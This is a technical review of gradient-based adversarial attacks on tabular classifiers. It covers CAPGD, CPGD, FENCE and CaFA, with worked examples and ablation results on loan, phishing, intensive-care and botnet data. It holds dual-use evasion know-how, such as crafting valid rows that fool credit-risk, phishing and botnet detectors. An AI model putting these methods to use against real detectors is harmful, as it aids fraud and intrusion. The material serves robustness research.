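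Suppose an applicant's loan is above the average and their income below it, so the flag is 1. If the attack raises the income past the average, the flag should become 0, and the penalty jumps from 0 to 1. Small changes to the loan or income leave the penalty at 1, so its gradient is zero for both features and nonzero only for the flag. Moving the flag from 1 to 0 is a change of 1, five times the LCLD budget. Repair could set the flag to 0, but the projection would then shrink the change and leave a fraction. The valid option is to bring the income back below the average, but the penalty's gradient does not move the income in that direction.

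### What it costs to adjust the weights

The simplest remedy for broken rules is a larger fixed weight, but it slows the attack. In the example with $a$ and $b$, a weight of 15 guarantees that the best point is valid. But each step then moves the row mostly back and forth across the line $a = b$, and only about a tenth of the step's length goes along the line, where the gain lies. At a weight of 150, the share is about a hundredth.

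An attacker can instead repeat the whole attack with different penalty weights to find one that suits each row. Rony and colleagues compared image attacks, including a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that tried up to nine weights with up to 10,000 steps each. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, this version needed about 78,000 forward passes through the network per image. Rony and colleagues' own attack needed 1,000 and found slightly smaller changes, and both attacks succeeded on every image. On one hardened digit classifier, the Carlini–Wagner version succeeded on only 3% of images.

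Searching for a separate weight for each rule is also unmanageable, because nine candidate values for each of the ten LCLD relations give about 3.5 billion combinations. In practice the search would have to use one weight for all rules, which leaves the problem of units unsolved.

Augmented Lagrangian methods adjust the weights during the attack. In the textbook version for an equality, the attack maximises

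$$3b - \mu(b-a) - \frac{\rho}{2}(b-a)^2.$$

The multiplier $\mu$ is the adjustable weight, and $\rho$ sets the strength of an additional squared penalty. After finding the best point, the method replaces $\mu$ with $\mu + \rho(b-a)$ and solves the problem again. If $b$ is still too high, the weight goes up. If $b$ has fallen below $a$, the weight goes down. Starting from $\mu = 0$ with $\rho = 5$, the example develops as follows:

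| Round | Weight $\mu$ at the start | Violation at the best point | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.208 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.065 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 0.019 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.006 | 1.49 |

The weight approaches the earlier threshold of 1.5 without our needing to know the slope of the gain. With many rules, each gets its own multiplier, so a rule measured in small units can build up a large weight. The violation shrinks by a factor of more than three per round but does not reach zero, so equalities would still need repair.

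The textbook version needs a lot of computation because every round is a complete optimisation. Rony and colleagues found it too slow for attacks, which usually take a few hundred steps, and found it hard to decide when a round should end. They update the weight at every step instead. This made the weight spike and the search unstable, so they smooth the weight with a running average. On one handwritten digit, smoothing reduced the size of the final change from 2.13 to 1.71. The attack also raises $\rho$ by 20% if ten steps pass without enough progress and it has not yet found an adversarial example. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, the same as PGD, but the method has several more settings, most of which they kept fixed across three image datasets.

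Those experiments had a single constraint, that the network must misclassify the image, and they minimised the size of the change. Rules between columns would need one multiplier each, which adds little computation because CPGD already calculates every penalty. But a multiplier can only rescale a gradient, and the gradient is zero where the penalty is flat. For the yes/no flags, the multiplier would therefore keep growing without giving the attack a direction to move in.

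No published attack on tabular data appears to adapt its penalty weights in this way. The fixed weight of 0.1 in the CaFA experiments comes closest. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues suspected that CPGD was weak because of its fixed step sizes, its failure to react to progress, the lack of a validity check between steps, and its single starting point. They did not list the penalty weights as a cause, and CAPGD still gives every penalty a weight of one. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* uses CAPGD unchanged, and its version of MOEVA also minimises the unweighted sum of the penalties.

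## Repairing dependent features and projecting back to valid rows

Penalties seldom fully remove a mismatch such as a wrong instalment, but the attack can calculate the instalment from the other three loan numbers. The repair operator $R_\Omega$ does this for every constraint of the form $f = \psi$, where $f$ is a single feature and $\psi$ is an expression in the other features. It replaces the value the gradient step gave $f$ with the value of $\psi$.

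For 10,000 dollars at a monthly rate of 0.01 over 36 months, $(1+R)^T$ is 1.43077 and

$$I = \frac{10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 1.43077}{0.43077} = 332.14.$$

If a step cuts the loan to 9,000 dollars and raises the instalment to 340, repair replaces the 340 with 298.93, so the row satisfies the rule again without any penalty weight.

An attack has to round a feature before recalculating the features that depend on it. If loans are in whole dollars and a step produces 9,499.60, rounding back towards the original 10,000 gives 9,500. The instalment is 315.52 dollars for a loan of 9,499.60 and 315.54 for 9,500, so recalculating before rounding would leave the instalment two cents too low. Rounding towards the original value, as Simonetto and colleagues do in their 2023 version, can only make a change smaller.

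Repair also works like a lender's system that computes the instalment. An applicant who asks for 9,000 dollars gets the new instalment without needing to know the formula. The attack must therefore treat the instalment as changeable, even though the applicant cannot set it directly. If the mask froze the instalment at 332.14 and the rate and term were fixed, the loan amount could not change.

CAPGD takes the gradient first and repairs afterwards, so the gradient treats the loan and the instalment as independent, although repair makes them move together. As a result, a step can lower the classification loss that the attack is trying to raise. Suppose that cutting the loan by 1,000 dollars raises the loss by 0.03 if the instalment stays fixed, but the resulting fall in the instalment lowers it by 0.05, perhaps because the network links low instalments with long, risky terms. The attack cuts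 the loan, repair lowers the instalment, and the loss ends up 0.02 lower than before. Differentiating through the instalment formula would have shown that the attack should increase the loan.

### Which rules allow a repair

When an equation has one feature alone on one side, the repair can set that feature to the value of the other side. An inequality doesn't determine which feature to change or what value to give it. For example, a row with 12 open accounts and 10 in total becomes valid if open accounts fall to 10, if total accounts rise to 12, or if both become 11. These rows are not all equally far from the original, and the network may classify them differently. Handling inequalities through penalties at least lets the classification loss influence the choice.

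Whoever writes the constraints has to decide which feature in an equation depends on the others. For example, one can solve the instalment rule for the loan amount instead of the instalment, so that the attack repairs the loan amount and the gradient changes the instalment. Solving for the interest rate is harder, because a 36-month term allows no simple formula and the attack would need a numerical search at every step.

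The order of repair matters when one dependent feature is calculated from another. Suppose the table also records the instalment as a share of a monthly income of 4,000 dollars. After the cut to 9,000 dollars, the attack must recalculate the instalment first and then the share, which becomes 7.47%. In the opposite order, the share stays at 8.30% and the row is still invalid.

Circular rules have no correct repair order. If $a = b + 1$ and $b = 2a$, the only solution is $a = -1$, $b = -2$. Starting from $b = 3$, repair sets $a$ to 4, then $b$ to 8, then $a$ to 9, and each pass moves further from the solution. One would have to solve the equations together, or rewrite them so that neither feature depends on the other.

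### Repair and the distance limit

Repair changes features after the gradient step, so it changes the row's distance from the original. Suppose loans run from 0 to 40,000 dollars and instalments from 0 to 1,600, with both scaled to between 0 and 1, and let the L2 budget be 0.025. Cutting the loan by 1,000 dollars uses up the budget. Repair then moves the instalment by 33.21 dollars, or 0.021 on the scaled axis. The repaired row satisfies the rule, but its distance from the original is now 0.0325, which is 30% over budget.

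Projecting after repair brings the row back within the allowed distance. L2 projection moves the row in a straight line toward the original, which gives a loan of 9,231 dollars and an instalment of 306.59. That pair is still valid, because at a fixed rate and term the instalment is proportional to the loan. L2 projection preserves any linear rule that both the original and repaired rows satisfy, because every point on the line between them satisfies it too.

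But the full instalment rule is not linear. If the attack also extends the term to 60 months, repair sets the instalment for 9,000 dollars to 200.20. If the repaired row is then twice as far from the original as the budget allows, projection returns the halfway point, which is 9,500 dollars over 48 months with an instalment of 266.17. The formula gives 250.17 for that loan, and the lender doesn't offer a 48-month term. Under the L∞ distance, projection clips each feature separately, so it can break even a linear rule.

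In the 2024 pseudocode by Simonetto and colleagues, CAPGD projects each row before repairing it, so a repaired row may start the next step outside the ball. The next projection pulls it back. The final check on validity, misclassification and distance rejects any row that still breaks a rule or exceeds the budget, so the order of projection and repair can't make an attack look stronger than it is.

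The order can make the attack look weaker, though. As published, CAPGD returns the row with the highest loss minus penalties without checking distance, so a repaired row just outside the ball can replace an earlier row that would have passed all three tests.

### What CAPGD loses without repair

To measure what the operator contributes, Simonetto and colleagues switched off the repair at each step and left the rest of CAPGD as it was. (The same study removes its other components one at a time.) They attacked five neural networks designed for tables. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, the mechanism behind language models. RLN learns how strongly to regularise each weight, STG learns which features to use, and VIME first trains on unlabelled data. The attack took ten gradient steps within an L2 budget of 0.5. On the LCLD credit data, robust accuracy came out as follows (lower means a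 stronger attack):

| Network | Before the attack (%) | CAPGD without repair (%) | CAPGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 38.3 | 27.1 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 17.9 | 2.6 |
| STG | 66.4 | 59.4 | 55.5 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 30.4 | 6.3 |

Against TabNet, full CAPGD found valid adversarial examples for 61.1% of the critical-class rows, compared with 37.0% without repair. Removing repair lowers the success rate least, in absolute terms, against STG, where even the full attack rarely succeeds.

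On the phishing data (URL) and the intensive-care data (WiDS), removing the repair operator changed robust accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is within the random variation between runs. On the botnet data, CAPGD found no successful attacks with or without repair, so those runs give no information about the operator's effect.

The constraints of each dataset explain most of this pattern. If none of the URL relations determines a feature exactly, repair changes nothing on that dataset. Most of the WiDS relations probably require that a patient's lowest reading not exceed the highest, which penalties can handle. Most of the LCLD relations are non-linear, and a gradient step alone almost never satisfies an exact formula such as the instalment rule.

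Since steps so rarely satisfy an exact formula, it is unclear how the attack without repair could still bring RLN down to 5.3%. It may have succeeded mainly by changing features outside the equations, or it may still have repaired the final row. Simonetto and colleagues describe the variant as lacking repair "at each iteration", which leaves open whether it made a last repair at the end. If it did, the experiment measures the benefit of repairing throughout the search, and an attack with no repair at all would do worse than the table suggests.

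The ablation is also better evidence about the effect of repair than a comparison between CPGD and CAPGD, because CPGD's update rule already includes a repair operator. The 2024 paper nevertheless presents the operator as new in CAPGD.

### Updating a family of features together

*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019), an earlier attack, enforces the distance limit during the repair. It groups features that must change together into families and gives each family one representative. At each step, the attack picks the changeable feature with the largest gradient. If that feature belongs to a family, the attack moves the representative along its gradient and then recalculates the others. If the new row is too far from the original, the attack halves the move and recalculates the whole family, repeating this until the row fits. In the loan example, if cutting the loan by 1,000 dollars put the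 repaired row over budget, the attack would try 500 dollars. The resulting row meets both the budget and the rule, with no later projection that could break the rule again.

A feature without dependencies takes an ordinary gradient step followed by L2 projection.

FENCE's recalculation uses a small set of reusable functions. For a rule such as $x_i = x_j / x_k$, the function changes $x_j$, keeps $x_k$ fixed and sets $x_i$ to the new quotient. Another function clips ratios to their allowed range, and another updates minimum, average and maximum values when the attack adds events to a log. FENCE can therefore maintain some inequalities directly, which CAPGD's repair does not do. However, someone has to define the families, the representatives and the order of updates for each new application, while CAPGD needs only the list of constraints.

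Chernikova and Oprea tested the timing of the repair on a classifier of malicious web domains. The classifier used 89 features from a company's web traffic logs, of which an attacker could change 31. They started from 412 malicious domains that the network had classified correctly and allowed an L2 distance of up to 20. FENCE succeeded on 98.3% of them. When they instead ran the Carlini–Wagner attack without any rules and recalculated the dependent features once at the end, it succeeded on 2 of the 412. Before the repair, that attack had fooled the network 98% of the time, but with impossible rows. One row had a single machine making 233.56 connections to a domain, but an average of 59.94 connections per machine.

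So late repair removed almost all of the attack's success, far more than in the LCLD experiment. But the two comparisons differ in more than timing, because the Carlini–Wagner attack changes nearly every feature and FENCE changes about four. A single repair at the end can undo more of an attack's progress when the attack has changed more features.

On network traffic from CTU-13, FENCE treats the features of each port as one family and adds connections instead of altering existing ones. In one example, it added 12 connections on port 443, with 87 packets of 1,292 bytes, and updated the totals, minimums and maximums to match. The neural network then classified the botnet traffic as harmless. At an L2 distance of 16, the attack succeeded on 99% of the 397 rows it started from. CAPGD failed on every row of a dataset built from the same 756 features, but it was limited to a distance of 0.5, and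 the neural networks also differed. Valid adversarial examples can therefore exist despite these constraints, but these results don't show whether family updates would find them at the smaller distance.

### Repairing once, after the attack

A 2026 evaluation by Silva and colleagues includes constrained variants of several older attacks. These variants correct the row only once, after the search ends. The correction rounds whole-number features and, for each category column, sets the highest yes/no entry to one and the others to zero. It does not repair relations between features.

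They attacked a network-intrusion classifier on 1,000 rows with four features, using two methods that need only the model's predicted labels. HopSkipJumpAttack changed the prediction for 81.8% of rows without the correction and 42.9% with it. For Boundary Attack, the rate fell from 68.8% to 9.4%. When the attacker aimed for one particular class, the correction reduced the success rate from 100% for both methods to 48.3% for HopSkipJumpAttack and 12.2% for Boundary Attack. Some corrected rows ended up in a different wrong class because the search did not recheck the prediction.

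These drops overstate how much late correction weakens an attack. Without correction, the attacks wrote values as high as 247,739 into columns that can hold only 0 or 1, so much of their apparent success came from changes that no valid attack could make. The results are also weak evidence about CAPGD on neural networks, because the classifier was CatBoost, a model built from decision trees, and none of the attacks used gradients. However, Silva and colleagues propose enforcing validity at every step in future work, and the LCLD ablation supports that approach.

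A2PM, which changes values within ranges and category combinations that the user sets in advance, did far better and changed 89.2% of predictions.

### Valid steps, mined rules and a solver

CaFA, the attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues that ends with a solver, keeps types and bounds valid during its search. The search, called TabPGD, starts from a random valid row within the budget. It moves feature $i$ by

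$$\alpha \, R_i \, \mathrm{sgn}(g_i),$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the classification loss and $R_i$ is the feature's range (not the repair operator). A feature that runs to 40,000 and one that runs to 40 thus move by the same fraction of their ranges. What happens next depends on the type:

| Feature type | What TabPGD does with the step |
|---|---|
| Continuous | Keeps it as it is |
| Whole-number | Rounds the result to an integer |
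| Categorical | Adds the gradient for each category to a running total and switches to the category with the highest total |

The attack adds up each category's gradients across steps because it cannot move a row part of the way from one category to another. If the totals after three steps are 0.5 for "student", 0.7 for "retired" and −0.2 for "employed", the row becomes "retired", the category with the highest total. The attack then clips every feature to its bounds and to the budget, and stops as soon as the network misclassifies the row.

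Rounding after each step could also keep whole-number features from changing. In the published experiments, one step is 1/3,000 of a feature's range, or 0.1 for a count that runs from 0 to 300. A reimplementation therefore has to keep the fractional part between steps or round differently.

Each denial constraint that CaFA mines from the training data applies to a pair of rows. In a bank's marketing data, for example, the previous campaign's outcome must be "unknown" for any client the bank has never contacted. A denial constraint can express this by forbidding two rows from having the same number of previous contacts but different outcomes. If the second row is a real client with no contacts and an unknown outcome, any attacked row with no contacts must also have an unknown outcome.

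The mining program accepts a constraint if no more than 1% of the training data violates it. The researchers then keep the 5,000 constraints that rank highest on measures such as how much data supports them. On the bank data, the selected set caught 75.1% of deliberately planted violations, but it also rejected 11.7% of genuine test rows. An exact formula such as the instalment rule rejects no genuine rows, except because of rounding.

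Constraints of this kind could not replace the instalment formula either, because CaFA's version only compares a feature with the same feature in another row and does no arithmetic. It could reject an instalment that is higher than a real loan's if the real loan has the same term and an equal or larger amount and rate. For example, if the data include a 9,500-dollar loan with an instalment of 315.54 dollars, the rule would reject an instalment of 332.14 dollars on a 9,000-dollar loan with the same rate and term. But it would accept 310 dollars, although the correct instalment is 298.93 dollars.

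If the changed row breaks a mined constraint, the Z3 solver searches for a nearby row that satisfies all of them. CaFA frees some of the features, starting with those that the constraints restrict least, and holds the rest at the values TabPGD chose. It uses a binary search to find the smallest number of features it must free, up to half of them. The solver enforces the relations, the types and a distance limit together, so fixing one cannot break another, as can happen when repair and projection alternate. However, the solver does not require the new row to be misclassified. Ben-Tov and colleagues hope that changing few features will preserve the misclassification, and they list adding this condition to the solver's task as future work.

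The 2021 attempt to correct PGD's output with a solver had the same gap and never made the network misclassify a row. TabPGD's solver has an easier starting point because the rows it receives already have valid types and break fewer relations.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether real web pages could be made to match the changed rows. They took 11 phishing pages from a public archive and tried to edit each page's address and code by hand to match the row that the attack had produced. At best, they turned about 55% of the pages into working versions that evaded the detector. Enforcing the mined constraints did no better than a variant that ignored them and only kept the number of changed features small. The constraints captured coarse facts, such as a character count not exceeding the length of the address, but missed finer dependencies between the proportions of different kinds of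 links, so a row could satisfy every constraint and still describe a page that nobody could build.

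## CAPGD: adaptive step sizes, momentum and two starting points

CAPGD uses penalties and repair to handle the constraints, and its search borrows from Auto-PGD, an attack on image classifiers. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built Auto-PGD because later attacks kept breaking defences that had looked strong against PGD. They traced part of the problem to PGD's fixed step size, because the result depends heavily on the value chosen and the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations. PGD also doesn't adjust to how many iterations are left or whether the recent ones made progress.

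Auto-PGD starts with large steps that explore the whole ball and halves them when progress stalls. The user sets only the number of iterations. Croce and Hein compared it with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, with and without momentum) on 43 image classifiers trained to resist attack. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy averaging 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the fixed-step version that was most often strongest. The main benefit is that users don't have to tune the step size for each new model.

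Croce and Hein also replaced the cross-entropy loss, because its gradient rounds to zero when a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, leaving PGD no direction to follow. Their alternative divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest class scores, so it needs at least three classes. The four tabular datasets have two classes, and CAPGD keeps cross-entropy. On a very confident network, an attack that starts from the original row could therefore fail to move, because the penalties also have no gradient at that row.

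### The algorithm

CAPGD maximises the same objective as CPGD, the classification loss minus the sum of the penalties, written $\mathcal{L}'$ below. In the 2024 experiments the budget $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 in the L2 norm and each run has ten iterations. A run goes as follows:

1. From the starting row $x^0$, take a gradient step of size $\eta = 2\varepsilon$ and project the result into the ball. Store whichever of the two rows has the higher $\mathcal{L}'$.
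2. In each later iteration, take another gradient step, project it, and blend it with the previous move.
3. Project the blended row and repair its equality constraints.
4. If the new row has a higher $\mathcal{L}'$ than the stored one, store it instead.
5. At certain iterations, called checkpoints, halve $\eta$ if progress has been poor.
6. After the last iteration, return the stored row.

CAPGD does this twice for each row it attacks, once from the original row and once from a random point in the ball.

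CAPGD's first step is $2\varepsilon$, the diameter of the ball. If the attack divides the gradient by its length, as in the 2023 preprint, a step of this size from anywhere in the ball ends on its surface or outside it, and projection leaves the row exactly at the distance limit. CAPGD therefore starts with the largest changes the budget allows and refines them afterwards, whereas CPGD starts with a step of $\varepsilon/10$.

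### Momentum

The second and third steps of the list combine into

$$z^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}'(x^t)\big),$$

$$x^{t+1} = R_\Omega\Big(\Pi\big(x^t + 0.75\,(z^{t+1} - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\big)\Big).$$

Three quarters of the new move come from the current gradient and one quarter from the previous move. Take a row with two features, measured from the original at $(0, 0)$. The last move took it from there to $(0.5, 0)$, and the projected gradient step now points to $z = (0.3, 0.4)$. Without momentum the row would go to $z$. With momentum the blend is

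$$(0.5, 0) + 0.75\,(-0.2, 0.4) + 0.25\,(0.5, 0) = (0.475, 0.3).$$

This point is 0.56 from the original, so the projection moves it back to $(0.42, 0.27)$. The row has turned towards $z$ but kept some of its earlier direction, which Croce and Hein wanted because the early steps are so large.

Momentum may also help on tabular data. If two successive moves of equal length point the same way, the blend keeps the full length, since $0.75 + 0.25 = 1$. If the gradient reverses, the blend has half the length. A search that keeps crossing the line $a = b$ would therefore make shorter jumps.

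The momentum equation contains an error in both preprints, from 2023 and June 2024. Its last term reads $x^t - x^{t+1}$ instead of $x^t - x^{t-1}$, which puts the unknown row on both sides. Leaving projection and repair aside, solving it gives

$$x^{t+1} = x^t + 0.6\,(z^{t+1} - x^t),$$

a shortened gradient step without any momentum. In the example, the row would go to $(0.38, 0.24)$. The algorithm listing in the June 2024 preprint has the correct index, and Simonetto and colleagues corrected the equation in the conference version.

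### When the step size halves

At each checkpoint CAPGD applies two tests, and failing either one halves $\eta$. One test counts how often $\mathcal{L}'$ rose since the last checkpoint. With consecutive checkpoints $w_{j-1}$ and $w_j$, the step size halves if

$$\sum_{i=w_{j-1}}^{w_j - 1} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{L}'(x^{i+1}) > \mathcal{L}'(x^{i})\big] \;<\; \rho\,(w_j - w_{j-1}), \qquad \rho = 0.75.$$

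The bracket is 1 if a move raised the objective and 0 otherwise, so the attack keeps its step size only if at least three quarters of the moves raised the objective.

The sentence introducing this formula is backwards in all three versions of the paper. As written there, the halving condition holds when the loss *has* increased for at least a fraction $\rho$ of the steps. Implementing that sentence would shrink the steps when the attack is making progress and keep them large when it isn't. The formula is correct and agrees with Croce and Hein's.

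The other test detects a search that oscillates without reaching a new maximum. CAPGD halves $\eta$ if it did not change the step size at the last checkpoint and the highest $\mathcal{L}'$ found so far has not increased since then.

Croce and Hein place the checkpoints at fixed fractions of the run, and CAPGD copies them. The first comes after 22% of the run. Each later gap between checkpoints is three percentage points shorter than the one before, but never shorter than 6%. Adding up the gaps gives the fractions, and multiplying each fraction by the number of iterations and rounding up gives the checkpoint. With ten iterations and a budget of 0.5, this produces the following schedule:

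| Fraction | Iteration | Moves counted | Rises needed to keep the step size | Step size if every checkpoint halves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.41 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.57 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.063 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.031 |
| 0.87 | 9 | 1 | 1 | No later step uses it |
| 0.93 | 10 | – | – | The loop has ended |
| 0.99 | 10 | – | – | The loop has ended |

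The loop in the published algorithm runs from iteration 1 to 9 because the first step happens before it. Only five checkpoints can therefore affect the search, and the smallest possible step is a sixteenth of the budget.

With so few iterations, the threshold $\rho = 0.75$ requires every move between checkpoints to increase $\mathcal{L}'$. Three quarters of three moves is 2.25, so all three must increase it, and three quarters of two moves is 1.5, so both must. Any $\rho$ above two thirds would give the same attack. From iteration 6 onwards, each checkpoint covers a single move, so one fall in $\mathcal{L}'$ is enough to halve the step.

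Croce and Hein designed the rule for longer runs. They compared budgets of 25 to 1,000 iterations and used 100 in their final ensemble of attacks. At 100 iterations, the first checkpoint covers 22 moves and allows up to five failures. Unlike a single move, 22 moves give a reasonable estimate of whether the step size suits the problem.

In CAPGD, a single move is an especially poor guide to whether the step size is too large. Repair can undo the gain even when the step was not too long, and the rule halves the step size anyway.

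More iterations did not help much in the one relevant experiment. When Simonetto and colleagues raised CAPGD's iterations from 10 to 100 inside CAA, robust accuracy fell by at most 3.5 points, for TabNet on WiDS. This probably understates how much CAPGD itself gained, because CAA runs its evolutionary search on every row where CAPGD fails.

### Restarting from the best row

Whenever Auto-PGD halves the step size, it also moves back to the best point found so far. Smaller steps make the search more local, and Croce and Hein argue that a local search should happen around the best candidate. Simonetto and colleagues kept this restart in their 2023 description of CAPGD, but the 2024 algorithm halves $\eta$ and continues from the current point.

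The difference could be considerable in a ten-iteration run. Suppose every checkpoint halves the step. After the checkpoint at iteration 7, two updates remain, with step sizes of 0.063 and 0.031. Ignoring repair, they can move the row less than 0.14 in total, even with momentum. If the best row found so far is 0.3 away, these updates cannot get back to it. The attack keeps that row but no longer improves it.

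The 2024 pseudocode may omit a step that the code performs. TabularBench's *Attacks*, the documentation for the released implementation, lists an option to use "the best restart", which is on by default. This might mean returning to the best row after halving the step size, or choosing the best of several runs.

### The best row can be an invalid one

CAPGD keeps the row with the highest loss minus penalties, even if that row breaks the rules. Suppose the search reaches a valid loan row to which the network gives a default probability of 0.45. The network now accepts the loan, so the attack could stop there and succeed. The loss is 0.80 and the penalty is zero, so $\mathcal{L}' = 0.80$. The next row lowers the default probability to 0.30 but breaks a rule by 0.10. Its $\mathcal{L}'$ is $1.20 - 0.10 = 1.10$, so it replaces the valid row. If no later row scores higher, CAPGD returns this invalid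 row, the final check rejects it, and the loan counts as correctly classified.

With two classes and cross-entropy, the attack can lose a success it has already found only if a replacement row breaks a rule or exceeds the distance limit after repair. A row fools the network when its loss exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Once the search has stored a valid misclassified row, any replacement must have a higher $\mathcal{L}'$. Penalties are never negative, so the replacement's loss is also above 0.69 and it too fools the network.

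A simple fix would be to test every visited row for misclassification, validity and distance, and keep any row that passes all three tests. This would add little computation, because the attack already computes the network's output and all the penalties at each iteration. The published CAPGD algorithm repairs equations at each iteration but, like CPGD, doesn't check validity then.

The released code may do better than the pseudocode. None of the documented options of the CAPGD class makes it prefer valid rows. However, TabularBench refers people who write new attacks to CAPGD as a complete example, including for the component that measures success together with constraint satisfaction. The implementation therefore probably tests for success somewhere, but the documentation doesn't make clear whether it tests every visited row or only the result of each run. CAA runs its check after each attack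 has finished. If CAPGD visited a valid row and dropped it, the original input would then go to MOEVA, which might find another valid row with more computation.

The documentation also separates repair during the iterations from repair at the end, with both on by default, so the variant without repair "at each iteration" probably still repaired its final row. The class defaults to an L∞ budget of 8/255, a convention from images, where pixel values run from 0 to 255. Reproducing the published attack requires setting the L2 norm and the budget of 0.5 explicitly. The documentation credits the class to *Towards Adaptive Attacks on Constrained Tabular Machine Learning*, another 2024 paper on CAPGD.

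### Two starting points

The 2023 version of CAPGD used a single starting point. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues added a second, random one to reduce the risk that the search gets stuck early among invalid rows.

From the original row, the first step is in effect a plain PGD step. The penalties influence the random run from its first step, because a random point in the ball will almost never satisfy an exact equation and will usually have fractional values where only whole numbers or categories make sense.

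The random start still affects the run after the long first step. In a space with many features, a uniformly drawn point usually lies close to the surface of the ball. With the 63 features of the URL data, half of these points are more than 98.9% of the way from the center to the surface. The gradient is typically almost perpendicular to a random displacement, so a step of $2\varepsilon$ followed by projection keeps about 45% of that displacement. The random run therefore continues from a different region than the run that starts at the original row.

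Anyone who reimplements the random start has to leave the unchangeable features at their original values, because the mask sets their gradient to zero and later steps could not restore them.

### Removing one component at a time

Simonetto and colleagues tested CAPGD without the adaptive steps, without the start from the original row, and without the random start. The table gives robust accuracy averaged over the five networks, where lower values mean a stronger attack.

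| Dataset | Full CAPGD (%) | No adaptive steps (%) | No original-row start (%) | No random start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 34.3 | 47.9 | 37.2 | 37.4 |
| LCLD | 18.3 | 23.2 | 27.5 | 22.8 |
| WiDS | 47.3 | 63.3 | 53.2 | 51.2 |

The adaptive steps matter most on URL and WiDS. The largest effect is for TabNet on WiDS, where removing them raises robust accuracy from 10.2% to 42.3%. On CTU-13, neither full CAPGD nor these variants ever succeeded.

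Simonetto and colleagues describe the variant only as CAPGD without the adaptive step, so it is unclear which step sizes the adaptive ones were compared with. The result depends on that choice. A constant step of $2\varepsilon$ would keep moving the row from one side of the ball to the other, while CPGD's schedule would barely move it. A well-chosen constant step might come much closer to the full attack, as it did in Croce and Hein's image experiments.

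On LCLD, removing the original-row start weakens the attack more than removing the adaptive steps. TabNet's robust accuracy rises from 6.3% to 33.1% without the original-row start, but only to 7.3% without adaptive steps. LCLD has the most non-linear relations among the three datasets on which CAPGD works, so a random starting point there may violate more constraints than ten iterations can repair.

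Each variant with one start also makes half as many attempts as the full attack, so some of the loss in performance could come from the missing attempt, whichever starting point was removed. The ablation did not include a variant with two random starts, which would separate these effects.

A second analysis of the same variants points towards more random starts. Simonetto and colleagues ran each variant with five random seeds and collected every original row on which it succeeded at least once. They then compared these sets with the set for full CAPGD:

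| Variant | Share of the combined successes that the variant found (%) |
|---|---|
| No original-row start | 98 |
| No random start | 87 |
| No adaptive steps | 83 |

Full CAPGD found at least 99% of the combined successes in each of these comparisons, which Simonetto and colleagues take as evidence that every component is needed. But the variant without the original-row start looks much better here than in the averages above, probably because successes are pooled across seeds. The five seeds give this variant five different random starts, whereas the variant without a random start repeats the same run five times (its results don't vary between seeds). Together, the five random starts find nearly all the successes of the full attack, which suggests that users with enough compute for more runs should add random starts. The released class allows this but makes only one random restart by default.

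The paper does not ablate momentum or the return to the best row after halving the step size. Its claim that all components of CAPGD contribute to the attack's strength therefore rests on experiments with the adaptive steps, the two starts and the repair operator.

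## How much CAPGD improves on CPGD

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues compared CAPGD with two other gradient attacks on all four datasets and all five tabular networks, with an L2 budget of 0.5. One was CPGD. The other was LowProFool, a 2019 attack that looks for changes a human reviewer would overlook. CAPGD and CPGD took ten iterations from each starting point, and LowProFool took 20,000 with a small step size. The table gives robust accuracy under CAPGD and CPGD on the three datasets where at least one attack succeeded (lower means a stronger attack):

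| Dataset | Network | CAPGD (%) | CPGD (%) | Before the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 10.9 | 91.9 | 93.6 |
| URL | RLN | 12.6 | 92.8 | 94.4 |
| URL | VIME | 56.3 | 90.7 | 92.5 |
| URL | STG | 72.6 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| URL | TabNet | 19.3 | 88.5 | 93.4 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 27.1 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| LCLD | RLN | 0.2 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| LCLD | VIME | 2.6 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| LCLD | STG | 55.5 | 66.4 | 66.4 |
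| LCLD | TabNet | 6.3 | 67.4 | 67.4 |
| WiDS | TabTransformer | 48.0 | 75.2 | 75.5 |
| WiDS | RLN | 61.8 | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| WiDS | VIME | 51.4 | 71.5 | 72.3 |
| WiDS | STG | 65.1 | 77.5 | 77.6 |
| WiDS | TabNet | 10.2 | 76.0 | 79.7 |

CPGD hardly lowers accuracy. Its largest drop is 4.9 points, against TabNet on URL, and on LCLD accuracy is the same as before the attack. CAPGD lowers RLN's accuracy to 0.2% on LCLD and TabNet's to 10.2% on WiDS, but it lowers STG's accuracy much less.

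LowProFool lowers accuracy in only one of these 15 cases, from 69.5% to 69.2% for TabTransformer on LCLD. It is a weak comparison because it ignores relations between features and most of the rows it produces probably fail the validity check. Simonetto and colleagues included it because they knew of no other public gradient attack they could extend to every feature type.

The largest gap between CPGD and CAPGD is 81 points, for TabTransformer on URL. *Towards Adaptive Attacks on Constrained Tabular Machine Learning* describes this in its abstract as a gain over "the most effective constrained attack", but that is true only among gradient attacks. MOEVA lowers the same network's accuracy to 18.2%, only 7.3 points behind CAPGD.

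Simonetto and colleagues also checked whether the attacks succeed on different rows. They again pooled each attack's successes over five random seeds, then added up the counts over all datasets and networks. CAPGD succeeded on 6,597 rows where both CPGD and LowProFool failed. CPGD succeeded on 132 rows and LowProFool on 3, and CAPGD succeeded on all of those too.

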